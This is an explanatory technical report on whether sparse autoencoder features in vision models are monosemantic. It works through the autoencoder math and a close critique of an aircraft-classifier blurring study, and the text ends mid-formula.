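# Can sparse autoencoder features in vision models be treated as monosemantic when their image regions matter to the prediction but are not cleanly isolated?

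## Sparse autoencoders, image patches and what "monosemantic" means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector, a list of several hundred numbers with no obvious meaning, as a handful of active features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing a person could name, such as a wheel or a row of windows. They call a feature that does so monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. The method became popular in research on language models and has since spread to models that classify or describe images. In these models, a feature activates on a region of the image, which may be too large for the thing the feature stands for, slightly misplaced, or shared with something else.

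### How an image becomes a grid of vectors

A vision transformer, now a standard kind of image model, starts by cutting the image into square patches. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) used patches P pixels on a side, so an image of H by W pixels gives HW/P² patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the smallest of their three models), and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also adds one extra vector to the sequence, the class token, and the final classifier uses only that one.

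Each layer then updates all the vectors in two steps. First, in self-attention, every patch can take in information from every other patch. Then a small feed-forward network processes each vector separately.

Convolutional networks produce a similar grid by combining neighbouring positions at each layer. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied one such network, a ConvNeXt-Tiny that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families. Its last stage turns each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of 49 vectors, each with 768 numbers. In both convolutional networks and transformers, a vector from a late layer contains information from the area around its patch as well as the patch itself, and in a transformer possibly from the far corner of the image.

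### Why one neuron may respond to unrelated things

Reading a 768-number vector one number at a time often fails, because each number is the activation of one neuron and a single neuron can detect several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether cats and cars shared some subtle property, they generated images that strongly activate the neuron. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared property linking them. Such neurons make a network hard to trace, because one connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 pairs of meanings.

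The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A model could therefore give each concept its own direction and store far more concepts than it has neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, writes this as m ≫ d, for m concepts and d dimensions. A neuron's axis then overlaps with many concept directions, so the neuron looks polysemantic.

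Packing concepts into overlapping directions causes interference, because reading along one direction picks up a little of every other active concept. Sparsity limits this interference. Cat whiskers and landing gear seldom appear in the same photograph, so their directions can overlap without much harm. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states that without high sparsity, interference cancels whatever the model gains from packing. Rare concepts are therefore the natural ones to pack, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. InceptionV1 fits this pattern, with more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) connects this with rarity, since a floppy ear appears in fewer images than a simple edge pattern.

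Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, the simplest of which is rotation. Two concepts may lie in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though there are no more concepts than neurons, and rotating the axes separates the concepts completely.

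Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a single on-or-off neuron that must help a model predict the next word from four mutually exclusive inputs, A to D. If the neuron fires only for A, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even where superposition is impossible. The result depends on the cross-entropy loss that classifiers and language models use. An autoencoder's squared-error loss need not reward mixing in the same way, which is one reason Bricken and colleagues expected its features to be cleaner than neurons.

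Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), has since taken back much of its account. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that architectural faults and weak tools had made InceptionV1's late layers look incoherent. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. *Zoom In* had coined the term superposition for a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination back out. For language models, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer.

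If Cammarata is right about image models, a well-built one has no tangled features for an autoencoder to separate. The autoencoder's own features might still not be clean, because it is trained on a different objective.

### What the autoencoder computes

Let x be one patch's activation vector, with d numbers, and let the autoencoder have n features. In the form that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, apply to vision transformers, the encoder computes how strongly each feature is active:

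$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

The ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero, so most features can be exactly off. The decoder rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each column of the matrix W_dec is one feature's direction in the model's activation space. The rebuilt vector is thus a constant plus a weighted sum of directions, and the weights are the activation strengths. Training minimises

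$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

where the left-hand term is the reconstruction error and the right-hand term, the sum of all the activation strengths, is the sparsity penalty. The constant λ sets the exchange rate between them. Usually n is much larger than d: Sharma used 8,192 features for vectors of 768 numbers. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and simply keeps the K most active features for each vector.

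In a toy example, a model has three neurons and its autoencoder has four features, with directions (1, 0, 0) for a wheel, (0, 0.6, 0.8) for an engine casing, (0, 0.8, −0.6) for a window row and (−0.6, 0, 0.8) for a painted stripe. The encoder takes the dot product of its input with each direction and subtracts 0.1. The input for one image patch is the vector x = (2.1, 0.66, 0.88).

- The readings are 2.1, 1.1, 0 and −0.556. After the subtraction and the ReLU, the wheel feature stands at 2, the casing feature at 1 and the other two at zero.
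- The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 0.6, 0.8).
- The squared error is 0.1² + 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.02. With λ = 0.2 the loss is 0.02 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.62.

Activations of 2.1 and 1.1 would have rebuilt the vector perfectly, with a loss of 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.64. The penalty therefore gives a slightly wrong reconstruction a lower loss than the perfect one. A TopK encoder with K = 2 and no subtraction would have returned the exact vector.

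The same toy example shows interference. Four directions cannot all be perpendicular in three dimensions, and the stripe direction overlaps with the casing direction. If a patch contains only a stripe of strength 1, the casing feature still reads 0.64 and fires at 0.54. A trained encoder can reduce such false alarms by learning weights that differ from the decoder's directions, but it is not guaranteed to remove them.

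The loss has no term for meaning, position in the image or the classifier's output. Bricken and colleagues consider the absence of an output term an advantage, because a feature's effects on the model can then serve as an independent check. Since the loss doesn't reward features for having a single meaning, researchers have to look for that property after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* is suitably comparative in stating that many features are substantially more monosemantic than individual neurons. It adds that some features have a causal influence on behaviour.

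### From images to text and back

Sparse autoencoders grew out of sparse coding, which began with images. Olshausen and Field published their sparse code for natural images in 1996, and by 2013 Makhzani and Frey were training k-sparse autoencoders, forerunners of TopK, to learn better image representations. The current interest in sparse autoencoders came from work on language models. In September 2023 *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* treated the search for a model's concepts as a sparse coding problem. The following month Bricken and colleagues took a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in its feed-forward layer, trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic scaled the approach to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

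Work on vision models followed from 2024 on. Much of it used CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Some used image generators or DINOv2, a model trained on images without text.

These studies feed different vectors to the autoencoder. Stevens and colleagues used patch vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used the class token, which summarises the whole image, for most of its measurements. A class-token feature can have a clear meaning but has no location, so the question of whether a feature cleanly isolates an object applies only to patch features.

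### Four properties under one word

Researchers use similar terms for clean features but define them differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* defines monosemanticity as the similarity between the inputs that make a unit fire. Olah and colleagues call a feature "pure" if it responds to a single underlying variable. Bricken and colleagues ask more of a useful decomposition. A person must be able to interpret both when a feature fires and what it does to later layers, and the two interpretations must agree. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another because the tests involve at least four different properties.

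*Coherence* is how similar the images or patches that activate a feature are to each other. *Spatial isolation* is how closely the patches where the feature fires match one object or part, with nothing else included or left out. A person can judge both by looking. Measuring *region relevance* and *feature effect* requires an experiment. Region relevance is how much the model's output changes when someone alters the part of the image that the feature marks, for instance by blurring it. Feature effect is how much the output changes when someone alters the feature's activation but not the image. Researchers usually measure it by suppression, which means setting the activation to zero, rebuilding the vector and running the rest of the model on it.

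A sparse autoencoder trained on aircraft photographs might have a feature that somebody has labelled "landing gear", whose fifty strongest patches all show a wheel, some of the belly above it and a strip of runway. The feature would be coherent because the patches look alike, but it wouldn't be isolated because every patch includes belly and runway as well as the wheel. If the classifier tells aircraft apart by their tails and windows, blurring those patches or suppressing the feature may not change its prediction.

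A feature could also be called monosemantic only because it isolates image regions cleanly. It might cover exactly the landing gear in one photograph, a set of boarding stairs in the next and an airline's logo in a third, even though these regions share no clear concept. If the classifier uses none of them, the experiments will again find no effect on its prediction.

Feature effect can also occur when the feature is not monosemantic and its image regions matter little to the prediction. Suppose the feature fires on unrelated patches, but its direction contributes directly to the score for "Boeing 737". Suppressing the feature lowers that score. Blurring the patches where it fires may do little if self-attention carried in the information from elsewhere in the picture and the feature keeps firing after the blur.

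In the remaining case, only region relevance holds. The feature fires on landing gear in some photographs and on engines or nose sections in others, and its activation always extends past the edges of these parts. The classifier relies on all of them, so blurring them hurts the prediction. Suppressing the feature barely changes the prediction, because other features carry the evidence in those patches.

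If the classifier scores the toy autoencoder's output by multiplying its three entries by 0.05, 1 and 0.5 and adding the results, the rebuilt patch scores 1.1. The wheel feature contributes 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 of this and the casing feature contributes 1.0, although the wheel feature is twice as active. Blurring out the whole patch would lower the score by 1.1, while suppressing the wheel feature would lower it by 0.1. A large drop from blurring is therefore no evidence that the feature which pointed to the patch carries the information, because blurring removes everything in the patch.

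Whether a feature is monosemantic also depends on the list of concepts used to describe it. A feature that fires on wheels, struts and gear doors has one meaning if the list includes "landing gear" and three if it names only the parts. The observer's list may not include the right concept. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and examines a direction that tracks entropy. Activation along this direction rises when a system warms up and when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that the direction must be polysemantic.

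Sharma's aircraft features were not perfectly monosemantic. Blurring the image regions they marked hurt the classifier more than blurring random regions did, but switching off the features themselves had almost no effect. Can a feature be named and used as a single unit of explanation if its regions matter to the prediction but it is not cleanly isolated? Saying that the classifier relies on its "landing-gear feature" claims more than that it relies on something around the landing gear. It also claims that one internal unit has that meaning and that the model's decision depends on it.

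## The aircraft classifier study: what blurring a feature's region shows

Sharma's photographs came from FGVC-Aircraft, a public collection that Maji, Rahtu and colleagues (2013) describe in *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft*. It has 100 photographs of each of 100 aircraft variants, such as the Boeing 737-700, and groups the variants into 70 families, such as the Boeing 737. Sharma trained the classifier to name the family, an easier task, because some variants look so alike that counting the windows may be the best way to tell them apart.

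The classifier was a ConvNeXt-Tiny pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Sharma cropped each aircraft photograph to the box around the aircraft, then used 80 percent of the photographs for training, 10 percent for validation, and 10 percent for testing. The classifier assigned the correct aircraft family to 92.2 percent of the test photographs.

Sharma then froze the network and trained the autoencoder on the patch vectors from its last stage. After that stage the classifier does little more than average a photograph's 49 vectors and score the average. If x_p is the vector at patch p, the logit for family c is, leaving aside any normalisation,

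$$f_c = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{49} w_c \cdot x_p$$

where w_c and b_c are the weights and the constant that the classifier has learned for that family. Each patch adds its own term to the logit, which matters for reading the results below. The autoencoder had a weak sparsity penalty and rebuilt the test vectors almost exactly, keeping 99.78 percent of their variance.

### The eight features

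For each of the 8,192 features, Sharma ranked every patch in the test photographs by how strongly the feature fired there and kept the top 50. Sharma then selected the 100 features with the highest average activation over their top 50 patches for visual inspection, and from those hand-picked eight that were easy to interpret and different from one another.

The table gives Sharma's description of each feature, the family that most of its top 50 patches come from, and the blurring results. In the last three columns, the number before the slash is for blurring the feature's region, and the number after it is for blurring a random region of the same photograph.

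| Feature | What its top patches show | Main family | Logit drop, one patch | Logit drop, 3 × 3 block | Predictions changed, 3 × 3 block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1420 | Flap track fairings (pods under the wing); also parts of the fuselage | A330, 36% | 0.622 / 0.058 | 5.846 / 1.111 | 54% / 6% |
| 1589 | Cockpits of old warplanes; sometimes noses | DHC-1, 78% | 0.514 / 0.077 | 4.765 / 1.205 | 38% / 10% |
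| 2545 | Rear landing gear; sometimes the engine region | Boeing 737, 100% | 0.784 / 0.092 | 4.303 / 0.827 | 4% / 2% |
| 2817 | Rear landing gear struts; various areas of the fuselage and near the engines | Dash 8, 100% | 0.328 / 0.070 | 5.644 / 1.179 | 24% / 2% |
| 3807 | Windows of business jets | Gulfstream, 90% | 0.269 / 0.129 | 4.221 / 1.240 | 16% / 6% |
| 3822 | Struts between the wings of biplanes | DH-82, 98% | 0.250 / 0.086 | 2.691 / 0.883 | 6% / 2% |
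| 3892 | Areas near the wings and engines | Boeing 747, 100% | 0.590 / 0.040 | 4.629 / 1.008 | 22% / 2% |
| 6392 | Windows of airliners | Boeing 737, 78% | 0.467 / 0.089 | 3.925 / 1.138 | 12% / 6% |

Each feature has a dominant theme, but none is limited to one aircraft part. The landing gear features sometimes fire on the engine or the lower fuselage, and the window features also fire on the body of the aircraft around the windows. Sharma treats the labels as approximate and doesn't find the mixture surprising, since the autoencoder was trained on the classifier's late activations without a list of aircraft parts.

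The family column gives another reason to doubt the labels. All 50 of the strongest patches for feature 2545 come from Boeing 737s, though nearly every airliner has rear landing gear. A feature for landing gear in general would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Feature 2545 might respond to a detail specific to the 737's gear, or to the combination of wheels, engine and low belly that a 737 shows from the side. "Boeing 737, lower rear" would describe its top patches about as well as "landing gear".

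### What the blur did

For each feature and each of its top 50 patches, Sharma made four altered copies of the photograph. Sharma blurred the target patch in one copy and the 3 × 3 block around it in another, then did the same in the other two copies at a randomly chosen patch elsewhere in the photograph. One patch covers about 2 percent of the photograph, and a full block covers about 18 percent. Sharma then ran the classifier on all the copies and recorded how far its output moved from that for the original.

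Blurring one patch lowered the true family's logit by 0.478 on average for target patches and 0.080 for random ones. Blurring a block lowered it by 4.503 for target blocks and 1.074 for random ones. The margin, which is the true family's lead over its strongest rival, also fell more for target blocks (4.909) than for random blocks (1.106). For all eight features, the logit dropped more when the target region was blurred than when the random region was, at both sizes.

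Blurring a single patch seldom changed the classifier's answer, doing so in 1.5 percent of cases for target patches (6 of 400) and 0.5 percent for random patches. Blurring a block changed the answer in 22.0 percent of cases for target blocks (88 of 400) and 4.5 percent for random blocks (18 of 400). The 88 changes were spread very unevenly across features. Features 1420 and 1589 accounted for 46 of them, and the rate for individual features ranged from 4 to 54 percent.

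A low rate of changed answers need not mean that the region matters little. Blurring the block around feature 2545 cut the margin by 5.693, nearly as much as the 6.294 for feature 1420, but it changed only 4 percent of the answers, compared with 54 percent for feature 1420. The likely reason is that the classifier started with a much larger margin on the 737s. If a margin of 10 falls by 5.7, the true family is still 4.3 ahead, which gives it a probability of almost 99 percent against a single rival. Sharma reports the drops but not the starting margins, so we can't confirm this from the published numbers. Still, the logit and the margin are better measures of region relevance here than the number of changed answers.

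The probabilities for single patches are less consistent than the logits. For feature 3807, the windows of business jets, blurring a random patch lowered the true family's probability by 0.020, while blurring the target patch lowered it by only 0.005. Feature 2545 shows a similar but tiny reversal. When the classifier is nearly certain about most photographs, one or two with less certain predictions can dominate the average change in probability.

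These figures also rest on fewer photographs than "top 50" suggests. The collection has 100 photographs of the DH-82, a biplane, so the tenth used for testing contains about ten. Yet 49 of the 50 strongest patches for feature 3822 show a DH-82, so each of those photographs must supply about five patches on average. The three changed answers for that feature could all come from one photograph. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, because many of the images they used to test a detector of AI-made photographs shared a background. They computed uncertainty by resampling whole scenes instead of single images, which widened the intervals by 5 to 64 percent but changed no ranking. Sharma gives no intervals. A correction of this size would probably leave the average difference between target and random blocks standing, but it could make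 comparisons between individual features worthless.

Sharma names several limits of the study. It covers only one classifier, one dataset and one autoencoder trained on one layer. One person assigned the labels by inspecting the top patches, and the eight hand-picked features may not be typical of the other 8,184. The blur removes local detail but may also disturb nearby evidence or produce images unlike the training data. The larger block marks a location less precisely than a single patch.

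### Nine patches against one

Sharma concludes from the much stronger effect of blurring the block that the evidence linked to a feature often extends beyond the marked patch into its surroundings. The logits give only weak support for this. A full block contains nine patches, and nine times the one-patch drop is 9 × 0.478 = 4.30, close to the measured 4.50. Because the classifier averages its patches before scoring them, we would expect the drops to add up this way if nine equally useful patches each lost their own contribution. The block result shows that the neighbouring patches matter to the prediction, but not that they work together with the marked patch or have anything to do with the feature.

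The average also hides large differences between features. For feature 2817, the landing gear struts of the Dash 8, nine times the one-patch drop is 2.95, but the block drop is 5.64. If the patches' effects add up, each neighbour contributed about 0.66, twice as much as the patch the feature marked. For feature 2545, nine times the one-patch drop is 7.06, but the block drop is only 4.30. Some of that gap may come from the edge of the picture, because Sharma clipped any block that ran over it and aircraft wheels tend to lie at the bottom of a tight crop. For a block clipped to six patches, the expected drop is 4.70.

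A block drop of more than nine times the one-patch drop would have other explanations besides context. *Occlusion*, the general name for tests that cover part of an image, compares the full image with an image that lacks one region. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, writes the result for a region p as

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(\mathcal{P}_p(x))$$

where P_p(x) is the image with that region replaced. The formula captures what the region adds when everything else is in place, and ignores every other combination. Suppose that a logit is 10 when at least one of an aircraft's two engines is visible and 4 when neither is. Blurring either engine alone costs nothing, while blurring both costs 6. The Shapley value, which averages a region's contribution over every order in which the regions could be removed, would give each engine 3. A row of cabin windows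 is redundant in the same way, because it runs through several patches and most of it survives when one patch is blurred. A small one-patch drop is therefore poor evidence that the patch holds nothing useful.

The ratio of target to random does not support the context reading either. It falls from about 6 for one patch to about 4 for a block, whereas one might expect it to hold steady or rise if the surroundings of a marked patch were special. But the random blocks were not a clean comparison, because Sharma describes excluding only the target patch from the random choice. When the target lies at the centre of the 7 × 7 grid, 24 of the 48 other patches give a block that overlaps the target block, and 8 of them give a block that contains the target patch. Overlap would raise the random drop and so lower the ratio. Consistent with this, blurring a random patch lowered the feature's own activation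 at the target by 0.033, and blurring a random block lowered it by 0.286.

The activation figures are the study's best evidence that context plays a role. At the target patch, the feature's activation fell by 0.310 when that patch was blurred and by 1.578 when the block was blurred. Both figures measure activation at one position, so the larger drop can't come from adding up drops across the patches in the block. The feature evidently depends on parts of the image outside its own patch. This only tells us what drives the feature, though, and the classifier may use those parts of the image in some other way.

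### What a random patch leaves open

In a photograph cropped around an aircraft, a randomly chosen patch may contain part of the fuselage, or just as easily sky or tarmac. A feature could therefore beat the random control just by firing somewhere on the aircraft.

A rough calculation shows how much of the effect could arise simply because the marked patches lie on the aircraft. It assumes that blurring the background has no effect and that every patch on the aircraft matters equally. If the aircraft covers half of the patches, the average random drop of 0.080 implies a drop of 0.16 for a patch on the aircraft, and the advantage of the marked patches shrinks from six times to three. For the advantage to vanish, the aircraft would have to cover only a sixth of the patches, which is implausibly little for such a tight crop. So on average the features probably do more than find the aircraft,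 but this doesn't hold for every feature. The one-patch drop for feature 3807 is only about twice the random drop, and an aircraft that covers half of the picture would account for all of that difference.

The assumption that all patches on the aircraft matter equally favours the features. A wingtip surrounded by sky probably matters less to the classifier than the middle of the fuselage, so a feature could score well by firing on any detailed part near the centre. Always blurring the central patch would be a useful comparison, especially as Maji and colleagues note that the aircraft in their photographs are generally well centred.

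Kuturin and colleagues built their test around competitors of this kind. They compared 15 attribution maps, which score every part of an image by its importance to the detector, with three control maps that don't use the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre and the edges in the image. They count a map as an explanation only if deleting what it highlights moves the detector's score more than the best control does, by a margin whose interval excludes zero. They call this criterion necessary but not sufficient. In images that an AI tool had edited locally, 12 of the 15 attribution maps beat the random one, so quite different methods can pass a comparison with chance. Which control is hardest to beat also depends on the images. In entirely AI-made photographs, deleting the centre moved the score less than deleting random regions did.

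The eight aircraft features passed a test that they could have failed, because even a popular explanation method can do worse than chance. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) removes pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from gradients, and tracks how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. On a set of semiconductor wafer maps, the area under the confidence curve for one network was 0.544 with Grad-CAM's order and 0.508 with a random order, where lower is better.

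The results of Kuturin and colleagues also show that a region can matter a great deal to a prediction without fitting any object, as with the aircraft features. On the edited images, an occlusion map beat the random map by 0.176 on the deletion test, one of the largest margins in the study. Yet its overlap with the region that the editing tool was meant to change was only 0.256, where 1 is perfect. The central blob had a higher overlap of 0.462 but could not reliably beat the random map on deletion.

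### Two features in the same place

Even a perfect choice of random patches would leave a problem that comes from the design of the test. Write T_j for the list of 50 photographs and patches where feature j fires most strongly. With B_p(x) for photograph x with patch p blurred, and y for its true family, the feature's result is

$$R_j = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{(x,p)\in T_j}\big[f_y(x) - f_y(B_p(x))\big]$$

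Feature j affects this number only through the list of places. The formula doesn't include the feature's activation strength, its direction or its contribution to the logit, so two features with the same list get the same result.

Suppose that one feature responds to an aircraft's wheels and another to the painted line on the runway beneath them, and that the runway feature's direction adds nothing to any family's logit. In two photographs both features peak at the same patch, and blurring it lowers the logit by 0.6 in one and 0.5 in the other. In a third photograph, blurring the wheel feature's peak patch lowers the logit by 0.4. The runway feature peaks one patch to the side, where the blur covers the edge of a tyre and lowers the logit by 0.1. The average drop is 0.5 for the wheel feature and 0.4 for the runway feature. If blurring random patches lowers the logit by 0.07, both features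 easily pass the comparison, although the classifier doesn't use the runway feature.

This worry is realistic for a dictionary of 8,192 features with a weak sparsity penalty, because many features may be active in each patch. It is also the reason to alter the features themselves. Doing so changed none of the predictions in Sharma's study.

The most direct way to fix the blurring test is to add other features as controls. For each photograph, a researcher could pick another active feature at random and blur its strongest patch. If the eight chosen features do no better than these, the experiment shows only that active features tend to fire on useful parts of the picture. A stricter control would use an autoencoder that has learned very little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built autoencoders with feature directions or activation patterns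 restricted to random values. These nearly matched fully trained ones on common measures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's behaviour. Autoencoders like these might also mark relevant regions nearly as well as trained ones.

To test whether a feature only locates the aircraft, the right control would be to blur another patch of the same aircraft with a similar amount of detail and at about the same distance from the centre. Choosing that patch requires an outline of each aircraft, because the dataset's bounding boxes also include background.

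The controls should also include an ordinary saliency map. Sharma motivates the use of sparse autoencoders by pointing out that a heatmap over the fuselage doesn't show whether the model has distinct, reusable features for what is there. The blurring test can't show that either, because it uses each feature only to pick out a location, much as a heatmap does. A heatmap takes almost no extra computation in this classifier, because the term w_c · x_p in the logit formula is patch p's own contribution to family c, and a map of these terms is a class activation map. If blurring the top patch of that map lowers the logit more than blurring the feature's patch, the feature is the worse guide to where the evidence lies. The feature might still be useful for its label, but the label would need separate evidence.

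### Blurred aircraft are not ordinary photographs

The classifier learned from sharp photographs. Blurring part of a picture may change the classifier's output by removing evidence or by making the picture unlike the training photographs, and the drop in the logit doesn't distinguish the two. Sharma chose blur over a block of plain colour to avoid sharp artificial edges, but acknowledges that blur can also make a picture unlike the training photographs.

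Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, show that altering pixels can change a model's prediction even when most of the image's content stays visible. They deleted, blurred or averaged out randomly chosen pixels, and for some images both convolutional networks and transformers changed their predictions. The models classified some altered photographs as a "jigsaw puzzle" or a "fountain". With AlexNet, an early convolutional network, a blurring test often failed to separate real attribution maps from random ones.

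Such errors can also favour one answer systematically. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the diagnosis to "healthy" while the tumour remained in plain view. They measure this *missingness bias* by comparing how often the model predicts each class on altered images, q(c), and on clean ones, p(c):

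$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q(c)\,\ln\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

If a model classifies 50 percent of the clean scans and 80 percent of the altered scans as healthy, the bias is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. If the proportions stay the same, the bias is zero.

The random regions in the aircraft study only partly control for how strange blurring makes a picture look. A targeted blur can make a picture stranger than a random one does, because blurred sky still looks like sky, while a blurred engine doesn't look like anything in the training set. Some of the gap between the targeted and random results may therefore reflect how much the blur changed the picture rather than how much the classifier relied on the region. A control patch with as much detail as the target would help here too.

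The objection applies more strongly to the blocks than to the single patches. Blurring 2 percent of a picture changed hardly any answers, so the pictures were still fairly similar to those the classifier was trained on, and blurring the target patch had a larger effect than blurring a random one for all eight features. Blurring almost a fifth of the picture produced a larger average drop, but one that is harder to interpret. Knowing which aircraft families the classifier chose in the 88 changed answers would help. If it labeled A330s as A340s, which look very similar, the blur probably removed the details that distinguish them, whereas labeling them as biplanes would mean that something else had gone wrong.

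Changing the replacement doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 ways of filling in a region, including plain colours, noise and shuffled pixels, though not Gaussian blur. They found that the better a filling removed information, the less the image looked like training data to the model. The ranking of attribution methods also depended on the filling. In the study by Kuturin and colleagues, switching from blur to the average colour reversed the sign of one family of maps' advantage on an earlier version of the detector.

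Blur lies towards the gentle end of that trade-off. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which uses it as one of several fillings, notes that blur destroys fine detail but largely preserves a region's average colour. Blurring the whole image before pasting the result into the region also lets in some content from just outside it. The aircraft test is therefore sensitive to windows and struts but much less sensitive to a large patch of paint. A feature that responded to an airline's colours might fail the test even if the classifier relied on it. This perhaps matters little in this dataset, where different airlines fly the same aircraft in different colours.

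A vision transformer offers a cleaner option, because a researcher can leave patches out of the computation. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared this with several ways of filling the patches on a breast MRI classifier. They removed patches in order of supposed importance and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. With black filling, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 for a random order. When the model's attention skipped the patches instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. A poor filling can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) explains that convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt lack this option because they need a complete grid of pixels, so any missing region has to be filled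 with something.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the model unchanged and fits a linear adjustment to its logits, so that its predictions on altered images match its predictions on the originals as closely as possible. For 70 families, the adjustment has 70 × 70 + 70 = 4,970 parameters. In the aircraft study, it would have to be fitted only on randomly placed blurs, because fitting it on blurs of the target regions could remove the effect that the experiment is meant to measure.

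Image generators can replace an object with something plausible. *What Do They See?* (2026), a study of driving models, removes one object at a time from street scenes and has a generator fill in the background, so that a change in the model's output reflects the missing object rather than a blurred patch. This would work well for landing gear, since aircraft in flight normally have it retracted. But Picard and colleagues point out that a generator can restore the evidence it was meant to remove. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, painting over the snow produces more snow. Painting over part of a row of cabin windows might likewise produce more windows.

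Cohen and colleagues avoid this by having the generator paint the region as the classifier's second choice of class and counting only changes to that class. For an A330 feature, this could mean painting in the corresponding part of an A340. But they had to leave out classes that their generator could not draw. It was particularly weak on fine-grained classes, so aircraft families would be a hard case. A simpler check is to repeat the 400 comparisons, replacing the blur first with the dataset's average colour and then with the blurred noise that *Hide and Seek* uses as a filling without content. If replacing the marked patches still affects the prediction more than replacing equally detailed patches on the same aircraft, blur did not produce the result.

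## Judging a feature by the images that activate it

Researchers usually name a feature as Sharma did, by looking at the images or patches that activate it most strongly and writing down what those examples have in common. This method is quick and doesn't require a list of concepts, but it covers only the strongest activations, and the label depends on the viewer's judgment.

### What the top patches leave out

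Sharma's test set has about 1,000 photographs with 49 patches each, so the top 50 patches are about 0.1 percent of the total. A feature may fire on thousands. Suppose one fires at strength 4 on 50 patches that all show wheels, and at strength 1 on 1,950 others, many of which show engines. Judged by its top 50 patches, the feature would appear to respond only to wheels, but those patches would account for 200 of its total activation of 2,150, or 9 percent. In Sharma's classifier, a feature's contribution to a logit is roughly proportional to its activation, so most of this feature's contribution across the test set would come from unexamined patches. Sampling patches from every level of activation would reveal that it also fires on engines.

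Even when the patches are the right ones, people describe them differently. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked people to name two features of an autoencoder trained on bird photographs. For each feature, participants saw five strongly activating images with the activation marked on every patch. Most decided that one feature responded to branches. One participant wrote "background/tree", another specified brown branches against a blue background, and a third thought the feature might track the bird's habitat or its size. All of these descriptions fit the five images, and only further images, such as a bare tree with no bird or a bird on a rock, could distinguish between them.

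### Measuring how alike the images are

Pach and colleagues wanted a number in place of the observer's impression. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* they proposed the MonoSemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another. A second vision model, the encoder, turns each image into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors gives the similarity s of the two images. If a feature has activation a_n on image n, the calculation first rescales its activations to run from 0 to 1, then averages the similarity over all pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs on which the feature fires strongly. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the formula is

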